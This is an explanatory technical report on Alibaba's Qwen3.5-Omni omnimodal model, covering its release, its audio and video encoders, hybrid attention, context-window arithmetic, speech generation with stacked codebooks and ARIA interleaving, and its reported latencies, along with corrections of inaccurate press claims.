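# Qwen3.5-Omni: Alibaba's omnimodal model of March 2026 and the decision not to publish its weights

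## What Alibaba released on 30 March 2026

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that takes in text, images, sound and video and answers in text or speech. The Qwen team, which develops AI models at the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, released it on 30 March 2026. People can type to it as they would to any chatbot, but its distinctive uses involve sound and video. It can hold a spoken conversation, or describe a film clip shot by shot, including the dialogue and sounds where they occur.

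At launch the team named three variants, Plus, Flash and Light, in descending order of capability, according to *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. Little is public about Light. The team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, published in April 2026, covers only Plus and Flash, and Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Omni-modal overview*, listed only those two as of November 2026. Published figures for "Qwen3.5-Omni" therefore refer to Plus or Flash, usually Plus.

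The public could try the model in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, and in demos on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites where developers share AI models. Alibaba also sells access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on Alibaba's servers. *Qwen-Omni*, an Alibaba Cloud programming guide dated the day after the launch, gives a short example. The program specifies the model (`qwen3.5-omni-plus`), sends the question "Who are you?" and requests both text and audio, in a preset voice called Tina. The model runs on servers in Singapore or Beijing and returns the answer in small pieces. The program prints the text and saves the audio as a file. A separate real-time interface keeps a connection open so that a microphone and camera can send input to the model throughout a conversation.

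The customer does not hold a copy of the model in either case. Alibaba had published the trained parameters of the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, for anyone to download, but did not publish those of Qwen3.5-Omni.

### What "omnimodal" means

In this report, an omnimodal model is a single model that takes in text, images, audio and video together and answers in text or speech. In a later version of its programming guide, Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3.5-Omni as accepting any combination of these inputs in one request. Alibaba's earlier models were more limited in combining them. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the older model on the same service, accepts text plus one other kind of input at a time.

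The word can also suggest that the model can do more than it can. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video, but its API returns only text or text with audio. Abdullahi (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet*, wrongly told readers of the trade site eWeek that the model can process all four kinds of input and "spit responses back in kind". Unlike some other AI models, it cannot generate pictures. If a user asks for a bar chart, it can at most write code that draws one.

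A vision-language model takes fewer kinds of input. It accepts text and pictures, often including video, but not sound, and it answers in text. Alibaba had released one, Qwen3.5, six weeks earlier, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement calls it a "native vision-language model". Given a video of a lecture, such a model can use the slides and the lecturer's gestures, but not what the lecturer says unless somebody supplies subtitles.

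Developers can build a talking assistant without an omnimodal model by chaining separate models. A speech recognition model turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesis model reads the reply aloud. Suppose a tenant stands beside a boiler that has started to knock, faster and faster, and asks in a frightened voice, "Is it supposed to do that?" The recognition model passes only those six words to the language model. Without any information about the knocking, its increasing speed or the speaker's fear, the language model can't determine what "it" refers to, and the best it can do is ask for more information. The synthesis model receives only the text of that reply and reads it in its default tone.

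Qwen3.5-Omni receives the recording as sound. An audio encoder converts it into a form the rest of the network can process, in slices of 160 milliseconds that each contain both the voice and the knocking. The slices stay in order and the model also receives written time markers, so it has the information needed to measure the interval between knocks. A part of the model called the Thinker reads these inputs and writes the text of the answer, and another part, the Talker, turns that text into speech. The Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations of the conversation, which let it adjust loudness and emotion to the situation, so it might be able to say "turn it off and step away" calmly and quickly.

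A single model has the background noise available but may still fail to use it. Engineers can also improve a chain by adding models that, for example, label background sounds or guess the speaker's mood, though the language model then gets only the labels that somebody thought to include. A chain also has an advantage, because its language model always works from text, the input such models handle best. During training, the Qwen team's model at first gave noticeably worse answers to spoken questions than to the same questions in writing, so the team added a training stage to narrow the gap.

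A chain also tends to add delay. In its simplest form, each model waits for the one before it to finish, although engineers can overlap the steps. The Qwen3.5-Omni team gives a theoretical delay of 435 milliseconds for Plus and 235 for Flash between a spoken input and the first sound of the reply, with one request running at a time.

### Tokens, context window and mixture of experts

A token is the unit a model processes, which can be a piece of text, a slice of sound or a patch of an image. Qwen3.5-Omni has a text vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, some of them whole words and others fragments. It represents audio at 6.25 tokens per second.

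The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the conversation so far and any attached files. Qwen3.5-Omni's is 262,144 tokens, usually written 256k (256 × 1,024). That is why the team can say the model takes in more than ten hours of audio. At 6.25 tokens per second, ten hours (36,000 seconds) uses 225,000 tokens, which leaves some room for the time markers, the question and the answer.

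Video uses up the window far faster than sound. The team's limit is a little over 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second. If that fills the window, a second of video takes around 650 tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as a second of sound. Alibaba's paid service limits uploaded files to 3 hours of audio or 1 hour of video. An hour of video can fit only with smaller frames or fewer of them.

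The Qwen team gives only a rough size for Qwen3.5-Omni, "hundreds of billions of parameters" (the numbers a model learns in training). The model is a mixture of experts (MoE), a network divided into many sub-networks, or "experts", with a small component called a router that picks a few to run for each token. Its total size therefore overstates the computation each token needs. The vision-language model Qwen3.5 uses the same design, and more precise figures are available for it. *Qwen3.5*, a weblog note by the developer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the team's numbers for the version with downloadable weights, which has 397 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion, or about 4%, are active in each pass. This saves computation but not storage, because the router may choose any expert for the next token and the computer has to keep them all at hand. Willison put the download at 807 gigabytes.

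### The earlier Omni models and the successor

| Model | Released | Takes in | Gives out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech |
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Text, images, video | Text |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | March 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | September 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | Text (the real-time version also speaks) |

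The split between Thinker and Talker goes back to the first model in the line, which Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) described in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion parameters and came out six months later. The Decoder wrongly dates Qwen3-Omni's release to April 2025. Simon Willison covered it on his weblog as that day's news on 22 September 2025, and the technical report is from the same month.

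The same article in The Decoder says Qwen3-Omni achieved top performance on 32 of 36 audio and video benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). On the model's download page, Qwen claims the best score of any system on only 22 of the 36, and the best among openly available models on 32.

An update to the hosted version followed in December. In the announcement, Qwen (2025) listed function calling, the ability to trigger actions in other software, among the features it planned to strengthen next. Qwen3.5-Omni has function calling and web search.

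Qwen3.5-Omni also descends from Qwen3.5, the February vision-language model. The team started the Thinker from Qwen3.5's trained parameters, reused its image encoder, and added its own audio encoder. Unlike the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Qwen3.5-Omni has no optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

The mode returned in the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Alibaba released that model on 18 September 2026 with a context window of 1 million tokens and reported an average score across 30 evaluations more than 26% above that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). The standard version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash returns only text, and Alibaba Cloud still directs customers to Qwen3.5-Omni for spoken replies to uploaded recordings.

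### The claim against Gemini 3.1 Pro

Alibaba launched the model with a comparison to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that also accepts sound and video. In the abstract of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Qwen team claims that Plus surpasses Gemini 3.1 Pro "in key audio tasks" and matches it "in comprehensive audio-visual understanding". In the introduction, the team claims a broader lead in audio, covering general sound understanding, reasoning about sound, speech recognition, speech translation and spoken dialogue. On sound and picture together, the team writes that Plus "reaches the level of" Gemini. The team makes no such claim for Flash.

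According to the same passages, Plus achieved state-of-the-art results, meaning the best scores among the systems compared, across 215 "subtasks and benchmarks". Most of the 215 are single languages within a translation or recognition test.

For recognition, the usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, testers compare the model's transcript with a correct one and count the words that are wrong (S, for substitutions), missing (D, deletions) and added (I, insertions). They then divide by the number of words in the correct text, N:

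WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

If a model transcribes the tenant's question as "Is it supposed to do this?", one word in six is wrong and the WER is 16.7%. A lower WER is better. Added words count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100%. The Qwen team measured 114.8% for a Thai voice from the speech company ElevenLabs. To test a generated voice like this one, a recognition model transcribes the speech, and testers compare the transcript with the script the voice was meant to read. Any mistakes by the recognition model therefore also count against the voice.

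The Decoder reported the Qwen team's claim that the model was ahead of Gemini on audio and level with it on audio-visual comprehension. But Yoonseo Lee, in the Korean outlet Digital Today, relayed a report by the Japanese site Gigazine that the model surpassed Gemini 3.1 Pro in both speech and video understanding. The Qwen team had not claimed that, and its own results did not support it, since Gemini scored higher than Plus on five of the eight audio-visual tests in the technical report.

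## How the model takes in sound, images and video

The Thinker processes all input as a single sequence of tokens. The tokenizer splits text into fragments from its vocabulary, and each fragment has a vector, a list of numbers that the network can compute with. Sound and pictures have no such vocabulary, so each goes through an encoder, a separate network that turns the raw signal into vectors for the same sequence.

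### Sound

The software first resamples the tenant's recording of the knocking boiler to 16,000 measurements a second (16 kHz), which is enough for frequencies up to 8 kHz. That range covers speech but not the highest frequencies of a cymbal crash. The software then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, it analyses a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds and produces 128 numbers for each window, one per band.

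One second of sound now takes up 100 columns of 128 numbers. If every column became a token, 44 minutes of sound would fill the context window. The audio encoder, AuT (Audio Transformer), therefore shortens the sequence 16-fold. Four convolutional blocks, which blend neighbouring values, reduce the 100 columns to 6.25, and attention layers then add information from the surrounding sound to each of them. This produces one audio token for every 160 milliseconds. Each token is a vector rather than an entry from a fixed list, so it can represent a pitch, a tremor in the voice and a knock at the same time. The team trained the encoder on 40 million hours of audio.

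Qwen3-Omni's encoder shortened the sound only 8-fold, to 12.5 tokens a second. Xu and colleagues put that model's limit at around 40 minutes of audio, or 30,000 tokens. Halving the rate accounts for a factor of two in the increase from 40 minutes to ten hours, and longer sequences account for the rest. The lower rate may lose detail, because two knocks less than 160 milliseconds apart can land in the same token, and the Thinker then relies on the encoder having recorded both. The technical report does not compare the two rates.

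In a live call, the encoder has to process audio before the recording ends. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder with attention windows of 1 to 8 seconds so that it could handle both short stretches of audio as they arrived and complete files. The team varied the window length again when training Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder.

### Images and video

The vision encoder comes from Qwen3.5 and uses the SigLIP2 design. It divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes an earlier vision-language model with the same type of encoder, in which a small network then merges each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one token. Qwen3.5-Omni appears to work the same way, since Alibaba Cloud counts one token for every 32 × 32 pixels. A picture of 1280 × 720 pixels comes to about 900 tokens. By default the paid service allows up to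 1,280 tokens per image and shrinks anything larger, but customers can raise the maximum to 16,384, which helps with a photograph of a densely printed page.

A video is a series of such pictures, and the software samples frames from it at a rate that varies with the input. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in video, reports that the encoder in the older Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames at its first step. Alibaba Cloud's token formula for Qwen3.5-Omni also counts frames in pairs, so two frames of video use as many tokens as one still image.

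A video's soundtrack goes through the audio encoder separately, and the software then interleaves the audio and picture tokens by time. At one frame a second, a pair of 720p frames covers two seconds, so the Thinker receives 12 or 13 audio tokens for every 900 or so picture tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni, the first model in the line, cut everything into fixed two-second chunks. Its successors line up sound and picture by when they occur, so the input doesn't need a set length.

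### Two ways of marking time

An attention layer compares each token with the earlier ones and draws most on those that match best. The comparison ignores order unless the tokens' positions are marked. Qwen's models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside each token's vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison between tokens at positions m and n then depends on the distance between them through the angle (m − n)θ, where θ is the rotation per step. Each pair of numbers has its own θ, so the fast rotations can separate neighbouring tokens while the slow ones separate distant ones.

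Qwen3.5-Omni uses TMRoPE (time-aligned multimodal RoPE), which gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. In a still image, all tokens share one time number, and the other two come from each token's row and column. For text, the three numbers are identical. For sound and video, the time number rises by one every 160 milliseconds. A frame shown 12.8 seconds into a clip and the slice of sound that starts at that moment both get the time number 80, counting from the start of the clip.

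Earlier models counted frames, so the same video seemed to run at different speeds when sampled at one frame a second and at four. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) introduced numbers based on clock time to correct this, but they caused a new problem in long videos. Over an hour, the numbers run to 22,500. If the model receives 1,024 pairs of frames from that hour, about 21 of every 22 numbers have no picture attached. The team found that such large and sparse numbers weakened the model's grasp of events far apart in time. The gaps also change with the frame rate, so the model would need training videos spread evenly over many frame rates, which are expensive to prepare.

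The remedy is to write the time out as text. In Qwen3-VL, a marker such as "<3.0 seconds>" precedes each group of frames. Qwen3.5-Omni has similar markers in seconds, which the team also inserts at random intervals in audio. The model can then use what it learned about numbers from ordinary text. The team replaced the clock-based numbers with these markers in Qwen3-VL but uses both in Qwen3.5-Omni, presumably because sound and picture have to line up more precisely than a marker every few seconds allows.

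Written markers take up space in the context window. A marker of eight tokens would add less than 1% to a pair of 720p frames. Frames from a long video are much smaller, at around 150 tokens a pair, so the same marker would add about 5%. The team calls the increase modest, but its technical report does not test the model with and without the markers.

An experiment suggests that position numbers influence Qwen3-VL less than frame order and written times combined. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, reversed the frames of short clips but kept each frame's original position number, so the position numbers conflicted with the frame order and the written times. On questions about the direction of movement, two versions of Qwen3-VL gave the answer that matched the reversed frames 61% and 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their answers matched the position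 numbers only 5% or 6% of the time. Molmo2, another open model, mostly followed the position numbers. Both versions of Qwen3-VL were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and neither takes in sound, so Qwen3.5-Omni may behave differently.

### Hybrid attention

With tens of thousands of tokens in the sequence, ordinary attention becomes expensive. For each token, the layer computes a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v), all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and mixes their values, with more weight on the better matches:

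oₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

Here oₜ is the output for token t, the sum runs over every token i up to t, d is the length of the key vectors, and the weights aₜᵢ add up to 1. The computer stores all keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and each new token requires another pass through all of it. Doubling the length of a recording doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

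Qwen3.5-Omni combines layers of this kind with cheaper ones called Gated DeltaNet, a design that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced. A Gated DeltaNet layer has no growing cache. It keeps a matrix S of fixed size, which serves as its memory, and updates it at each token:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The output is oₜ = Sₜ qₜ, so the layer reads the memory by multiplying it by the query. Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the current token, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that links the key to the value. The layer computes αₜ and βₜ from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1. The first sets how much of the old memory survives, and the second how strongly the layer writes the new value. The same rule is easier to follow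 in this form:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The expression in brackets is the difference, or delta, between the new value and what the faded memory returns for that key. The layer adds a share of that difference, set by β, to the memory. Suppose, for simplicity, that the key has length 1 and the values are single numbers. If the memory returns 10 for the key, the new value is 4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, then the old entry fades to 9 and the difference is −5. Adding half of that difference brings the entry to 6.5. If β were 1, the new value would replace the old one completely.

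Yang and colleagues combined two older methods. Mamba2 has only the fading, so to forget one entry it has to weaken all of them. The original DeltaNet has only the correction, which changes one entry at a time, so it can't clear its memory quickly when the subject changes, as may happen at a cut in a film. In the combined rule, a single number, β, controls both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) identifies this as a limitation and presents a version with separate controls, which did better in tests on small models.

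A fixed-size memory also has limited capacity. It can keep at most as many entries fully separate as the key vectors have dimensions, and beyond that the entries start to interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues hid a number in a long text and asked a 1.3-billion-parameter model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers to retrieve it. The model succeeded 92.2% of the time with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 29.6% of the time with texts twice as long. That would be a serious weakness in a model meant to find one remark in a ten-hour recording.

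This is why some layers keep full attention. On the download page of the open 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, Qwen lists 60 layers in groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives evidence that the full-attention layers do most of the exact recall. Halving the Gated DeltaNet memory in a smaller hybrid, Qwen3.5 9B, left its long-context retrieval intact, but the same cut harmed a model with no full attention.

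The published dimensions of the 397-billion-parameter model give a rough idea of the memory saving. Each of its 15 full-attention layers stores 1,024 numbers per token (two key heads and two value heads of 256 numbers each). At two bytes per number, a full window of 262,144 tokens needs a cache of about 8 gigabytes. If all 60 layers used full attention, the cache would need about 32 gigabytes. The memory matrices of the 45 Gated DeltaNet layers take up roughly 94 megabytes at the same precision, regardless of input length. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), these layers also store a short, fixed-size history of recent inputs.

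The cache therefore still grows with the input, but at a quarter of the rate. The smaller cache helps most while the model is writing its answer, because the computer has to reread the cache for every new token. It also lets one machine serve more users. The Qwen team took the hybrid design from Qwen3.5 but hasn't said how many layers Plus or Flash has, so their caches may be larger or smaller than these figures.

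### How the model chooses experts

In the open Qwen3.5 model, a set of 512 experts follows the attention or DeltaNet step in every layer. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector and sends the token to the ten with the highest scores. One further expert processes every token, and the layer combines the results. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so a slice of audio and the video frame beside it can go through different experts. Nobody assigns experts to sound or pictures, so any specialisation develops in training.

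Qwen3.5-Omni has the same kind of design, but the team hasn't published how many experts it has or how many run for each token. The team gives a rough total of "hundreds of billions" of parameters, but doesn't say whether this refers to Plus or Flash, which it describes as very different in scale. For Qwen3-Omni, Xu and colleagues listed the size of every component, including 650 million parameters for the audio encoder and 30 billion for the Thinker, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The corresponding table for Qwen3.5-Omni has no sizes.

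### How much fits in the context window

Ten hours of sound takes 225,000 tokens, which leaves 37,144 of the 262,144-token window for everything else. If a marker late in the recording takes ten tokens, there is room for about one every ten seconds. Alibaba Cloud bills sound at 7 tokens a second, slightly more than the encoder produces. Even at that rate, ten hours would take 252,000 tokens and fit in the window.

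The team's video limit is 400 seconds of 720p at one frame a second. That makes 400 frames, or 200 pairs, and at 900 tokens a pair they take up 180,000 picture tokens. The soundtrack adds 2,500, so a second of video uses about 450 tokens. The earlier estimate of 650 was higher because it assumed a full window. The limit probably reflects a cap on picture tokens rather than the size of the window. Alibaba Cloud's formula allows 180,224 picture tokens per video, eleven sixteenths of the window, and 400 seconds of 720p uses nearly all of them.

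One reviewer gave the model a 50-minute episode, seven and a half times the limit. At 720p and one frame a second, the episode's frames alone would take 1.35 million tokens, about five times the context window. The reviewer's settings are unknown, but Alibaba Cloud's formula shows how its paid service makes a file of that length fit in the window.

The service starts at two frames a second, with at most 640 tokens per pair. Once a video is longer than about 4 minutes 40 seconds, that would exceed the cap of 180,224, and the service begins to shrink the frames. At about 17 minutes the video reaches another limit, 2,048 frames in total, and from then on the service spaces the frames further apart. For a widescreen video the results are as follows:

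| Video | Frames | Frame size | Picture tokens | Sound tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 seconds, 720p, one frame a second | 400 | 1280 × 720 | 180,000 | 2,500 |
| 50 minutes, same settings | 3,000 | 1280 × 720 | 1,350,000 | 18,750 |
| 50 minutes, Alibaba Cloud's formula | 2,048 | 544 × 288 | 156,672 | 18,750 |
| 1 hour, Alibaba Cloud's formula | 2,048 | 544 × 288 | 156,672 | 22,500 |

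The 50-minute episode then takes about 175,000 tokens plus the time markers, and fits easily. The model gets one frame roughly every 1.5 seconds, each with about a sixth of the pixels in a 720p frame. Small writing in a letter or on a phone screen may be unreadable at that size, and a quick glance between two characters can fall between frames. The soundtrack still gets its full 6.25 tokens a second. A good summary would therefore be stronger evidence that the model can follow an hour of dialogue than that it can follow the pictures.

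By the same formula, even a three-hour film would fit, at about 224,000 tokens before the time markers, because the number of frames is capped. Alibaba Cloud must therefore have another reason for limiting video to one hour. It may be quality, since a three-hour film would get only about one frame every five seconds.

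## How the model speaks while it is still composing the answer

The Thinker generates the answer one token at a time, and the Talker starts turning the first tokens into speech before the Thinker has finished.

This overlap is brief. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Thinker in Plus writes about 57 tokens a second when it serves a single request. Speech covers only three or four text tokens a second, by the estimate in *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a small open omnimodal model. A 100-token answer is therefore written in under two seconds but takes about half a minute to say. If the Talker waited for the full text, the user would hear nothing for almost two seconds, or for about ten seconds if the answer were 600 tokens long.

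The difference in speed is also a reason to use two networks. In some models, the main network produces the speech tokens itself, typically about 25 a second. Cui and colleagues write that this slows the main network down and tends to weaken its language ability.

### What the Talker receives

The Talker works from the text of the conversation so far, the Thinker's internal representations of the sounds and images, and the new text as it arrives. A separate system prompt specifies the voice, either in words or through a sample of encoded speech. The model clones voices from such samples.

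The Talker receives text as plain tokens, without the Thinker's internal representations of them. Xu and colleagues introduced this arrangement in Qwen3-Omni because they considered the tokens and the representations equivalent in information. It also lets a developer put a safety filter or a search tool between the Thinker and the Talker and change the text before it is spoken. The Talker still receives the Thinker's representations of sound, because plain text would lose the fear in the tenant's voice.

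The Thinker and the Talker both start work while the user is still talking. As soon as the Thinker has processed one chunk of the input, the Talker takes in the result while the Thinker moves on to the next chunk. Little of the input is therefore left to process when the user stops speaking.

### Speech as stacked codebooks

The Talker generates speech in short frames. The Qwen team doesn't state their length, but it can be calculated from the published timings. Flash takes 14.2 milliseconds to generate a frame, and its real-time factor, the time taken to generate speech divided by the length of that speech, is 0.178. A frame therefore lasts 14.2 / 0.178, or about 80 milliseconds. The figures for Plus, 14.9 milliseconds and 0.187, give the same result. That is 12.5 frames a second, the rate Xu and colleagues gave for Qwen3-Omni, so the team apparently kept the same rate for outgoing speech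 when it halved the token rate for incoming sound.

Qwen3.5-Omni's speech has 24,000 measurements a second, or 1,920 per frame. Predicting them one by one would be far too slow, so the Talker predicts a few codes for each frame instead. Each code points to an entry in a codebook, a numbered list of vectors that the system learned in training.

A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to cover every voice, pitch and speech sound. Residual vector quantisation (RVQ) uses several small ones in sequence, each of which corrects the error left by those before it. If x is the vector for a frame, the procedure is:

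r₀ = x

cₖ = the entry in codebook k closest to rₖ₋₁

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ − cₖ

Here rₖ is the residual, the part of x that the first k codebooks haven't captured. The sum of the chosen entries, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …, approximates x. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose x is 7.25 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.25. A second codebook of whole numbers from −2 to 2 supplies 2, and a third with steps of 0.2 supplies 0.2. Together, the three short codebooks give 7.2.

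The Qwen team hasn't published the number of codebooks in Qwen3.5-Omni. For a related model that only generates speech, the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives 16 codebooks of 2,048 entries each, also at 12.5 frames a second. Each code takes 11 bits, so a frame takes 176 bits and a second of speech takes 2,200. A single codebook would need about 10⁵³ entries to cover every combination possible in one frame. In that model, the first codebook mainly captures what the speaker is saying. The other 15 form the residual stack and add acoustic detail such as timbre.

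### From codes to sound

The Talker's main network predicts only the first of the 16 codes in each frame. A much smaller network, the multi-token prediction (MTP) module, then fills in the rest one after another. If the main network had to predict all 16, it would have to run 200 times a second to keep up with playback. In Qwen3-Omni, the MTP module has 80 million parameters, while the Talker's main network has 3 billion, of which 300 million are active at a time. The MTP module still takes longer, at 14 milliseconds per frame against about 7 for the main network, presumably because it runs many times in a row.

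The last component, Code2Wav, converts the codes into a sound wave. It is a causal convolutional network, so it uses only the current and earlier frames. It can produce the sound for a frame as soon as the codes are ready, in 3 to 5 milliseconds.

Qwen2.5-Omni used a slower decoder that worked on blocks of codes and had to wait for later ones. Qwen3-TTS comes in two versions, one with a block-based decoder and one with stacked codebooks and a causal decoder, and the Qwen team measured the delay in both. The block-based version has to generate 16 codes before it can decode the first eight. With one request at a time, its 1.7-billion-parameter model took 150 milliseconds to produce the first sound, compared with 101 for the causal version. With six requests at once, the times were 523 and 333 milliseconds.

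Playing each frame as soon as it is ready would be inefficient, because the computer would have to schedule and send each one separately. Qwen3-TTS therefore bundles four frames into a 320-millisecond packet. The Qwen team doesn't give the packet size for Qwen3.5-Omni.

### Why text and speech fall out of step

Suppose the Thinker writes "Turn it off, and step away." and the tokenizer splits this into eight tokens, one for each of the six words and two punctuation marks. The sentence might last 3.2 seconds, or 40 speech frames, if spoken slowly with a pause at the comma. If each frame counts as one speech token, there are five speech tokens for every text token. In a hurried voice there might be three. The ratio also varies between languages, because the tokenizer uses one token for a whole word in some languages and several in others.

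Qwen3-Omni fed the Talker text and speech on two parallel tracks. The Decoder describes this as a rigid 1:1 mapping, with one text token for each audio token. If eight text tokens took 40 audio frames to speak, all the text would arrive within the first eight frames, or 0.64 seconds. For the other 32 frames, the Talker would get no new text and would have to keep track of which words it had already spoken, or it could skip one. In a language that needs many tokens per word, the text might arrive too slowly for the voice, because the mapping limits it to 12.5 tokens a second.

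The Qwen team blames the mismatch for skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers. Numbers are hard because a few characters can take a long time to say, and because the right reading often depends on what follows, as with the "3" in "3 May" and "3/4". The pronunciation of ordinary words can also depend on the next word. Cui and colleagues give the example of "the", which many English speakers pronounce differently in "the apple" and "the car".

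Another common method puts text and speech into a single stream at a fixed ratio. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model with a mode that alternates one text token with one 160-millisecond step of audio until the text runs out, then continues with audio alone. For the boiler sentence, the text would run out after 1.28 seconds. A different fixed ratio could suit this sentence better, but no single ratio suits every language and speaking speed.

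An experiment by Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-Stream*, suggests that a fixed ratio can make speech much less accurate. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter English speech model. One alternated five text tokens with six speech frames, and the other matched each group of words to the stretch of speech in which the speaker said them. The word error rate was 7.67% with the fixed ratio and 3.54% with the matched timing. The main problem was extra speech rather than skipped words. The fixed-ratio version produced 39 recordings with error rates above 50%, and in 29 of those the voice read the whole text and then kept talking. The matched version had learned where each short segment ends, while the fixed-ratio version got only one signal to stop, at the end of the recording.

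### The ARIA rule

ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) also puts text and speech tokens into one stream, but with a ratio that varies from one item to the next. An item is a piece of text together with its speech. For every prefix of the stream, meaning everything from the start up to some point, the rule is:

Sₚ / Tₚ ≤ S / T

Sₚ and Tₚ are the numbers of speech and text tokens in the prefix, and S and T are the totals for the whole item. For the boiler sentence, S / T is 40 / 8 = 5. After "Turn it off", the stream has three text tokens, so it may have at most 15 speech tokens, or 1.2 seconds of sound. The sixteenth speech token can come only after the comma.

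The share of the speech generated so far can never exceed the share of the text received, but text may run ahead of speech by any amount. A stream with all eight text tokens followed by all 40 speech tokens would satisfy this rule, though the Talker would have to wait for the complete sentence before speaking.

This simplicity is useful in training because ARIA needs only two totals per item. Shi and colleagues needed the start and end time of every word, which they estimated with alignment software for about 40,000 hours of recordings.

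However, the rule alone doesn't guarantee that the text arrives in time. Suppose a different eight-token answer, also 40 frames long, opens with three quick words that take nine frames and ends with a long number. The rule permits 15 speech tokens after the third text token, but from the tenth frame the Talker should be saying the number, which may not have entered the stream yet. To avoid this, the text has to run further ahead than the rule requires. The Thinker writes fast enough for that, but the Qwen team doesn't explain how it chose among the many orderings of text and speech tokens that satisfy the rule for the training data.

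The team also doesn't explain how the rule works in a live conversation. In training, both totals are known because the recording is complete. In a conversation, the Talker begins to speak before the Thinker has finished the text, so neither total is known and there is no S / T to compare with. The Talker may have learned a suitable pace from the training examples, or the software may use a typical ratio for each language.

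ARIA stops speech from getting ahead of text, but Cui and colleagues keep text from getting too far ahead of speech. In each one-second chunk, their model generates only as much text as it can speak in about that time, so that its speech doesn't lag behind what the camera and microphone are picking up. It waits until the next chunk to speak the last few text tokens of the current one, so that it has a little upcoming text to use when generating speech.

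The Qwen team says ARIA makes speech more natural and stable with little added delay, but it hasn't published an experiment comparing the same model with and without ARIA. The Plus model makes slightly fewer errors than Qwen3-Omni when reading test sentences aloud, but it is also much larger and was trained differently, so the improvement could have other causes. The team did keep ARIA in its next model, along with the stacked codebooks and the MTP module, according to *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). It changed the decoder to produce 48,000 audio samples a second instead of 24,000, which allows for higher frequencies.

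### How long the user waits

The Qwen team reports these times, in milliseconds, from the input to the first playable sound:

| Simultaneous requests | Plus, audio input | Plus, video input | Flash, audio input | Flash, video input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 435 | 651 | 235 | 426 |
| 4 | 619 | 1,515 | 298 | 891 |
| 8 | 955 | 1,980 | 352 | 1,625 |

These theoretical times come from the team's own servers, using an internal version of vLLM, a program for running language models. The team doesn't name the hardware. It warns against strictly comparing Plus with Flash, because it divided the work among processors differently for each model.

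With one audio request, Flash is as fast as Qwen3-Omni, which took 234 milliseconds. With four at once, Flash took 298 milliseconds and Qwen3-Omni took 728, though the hardware may have differed.

Most of the extra delay under load comes from the Thinker. With eight video requests at once, Plus takes 1,243 milliseconds to write its first text token, up from 377 with one. The Talker's time to its first piece of audio rises only from 56 to 116 milliseconds. For a single audio request, the Thinker's 162 milliseconds, the Talker's 54 and the decoder's 3 to 5 add up to about half of the total delay of 435 milliseconds. The team says that the stage times can't simply be added because ARIA mixes text and speech in one stream. The Talker may spend part of the remaining time waiting for more text.

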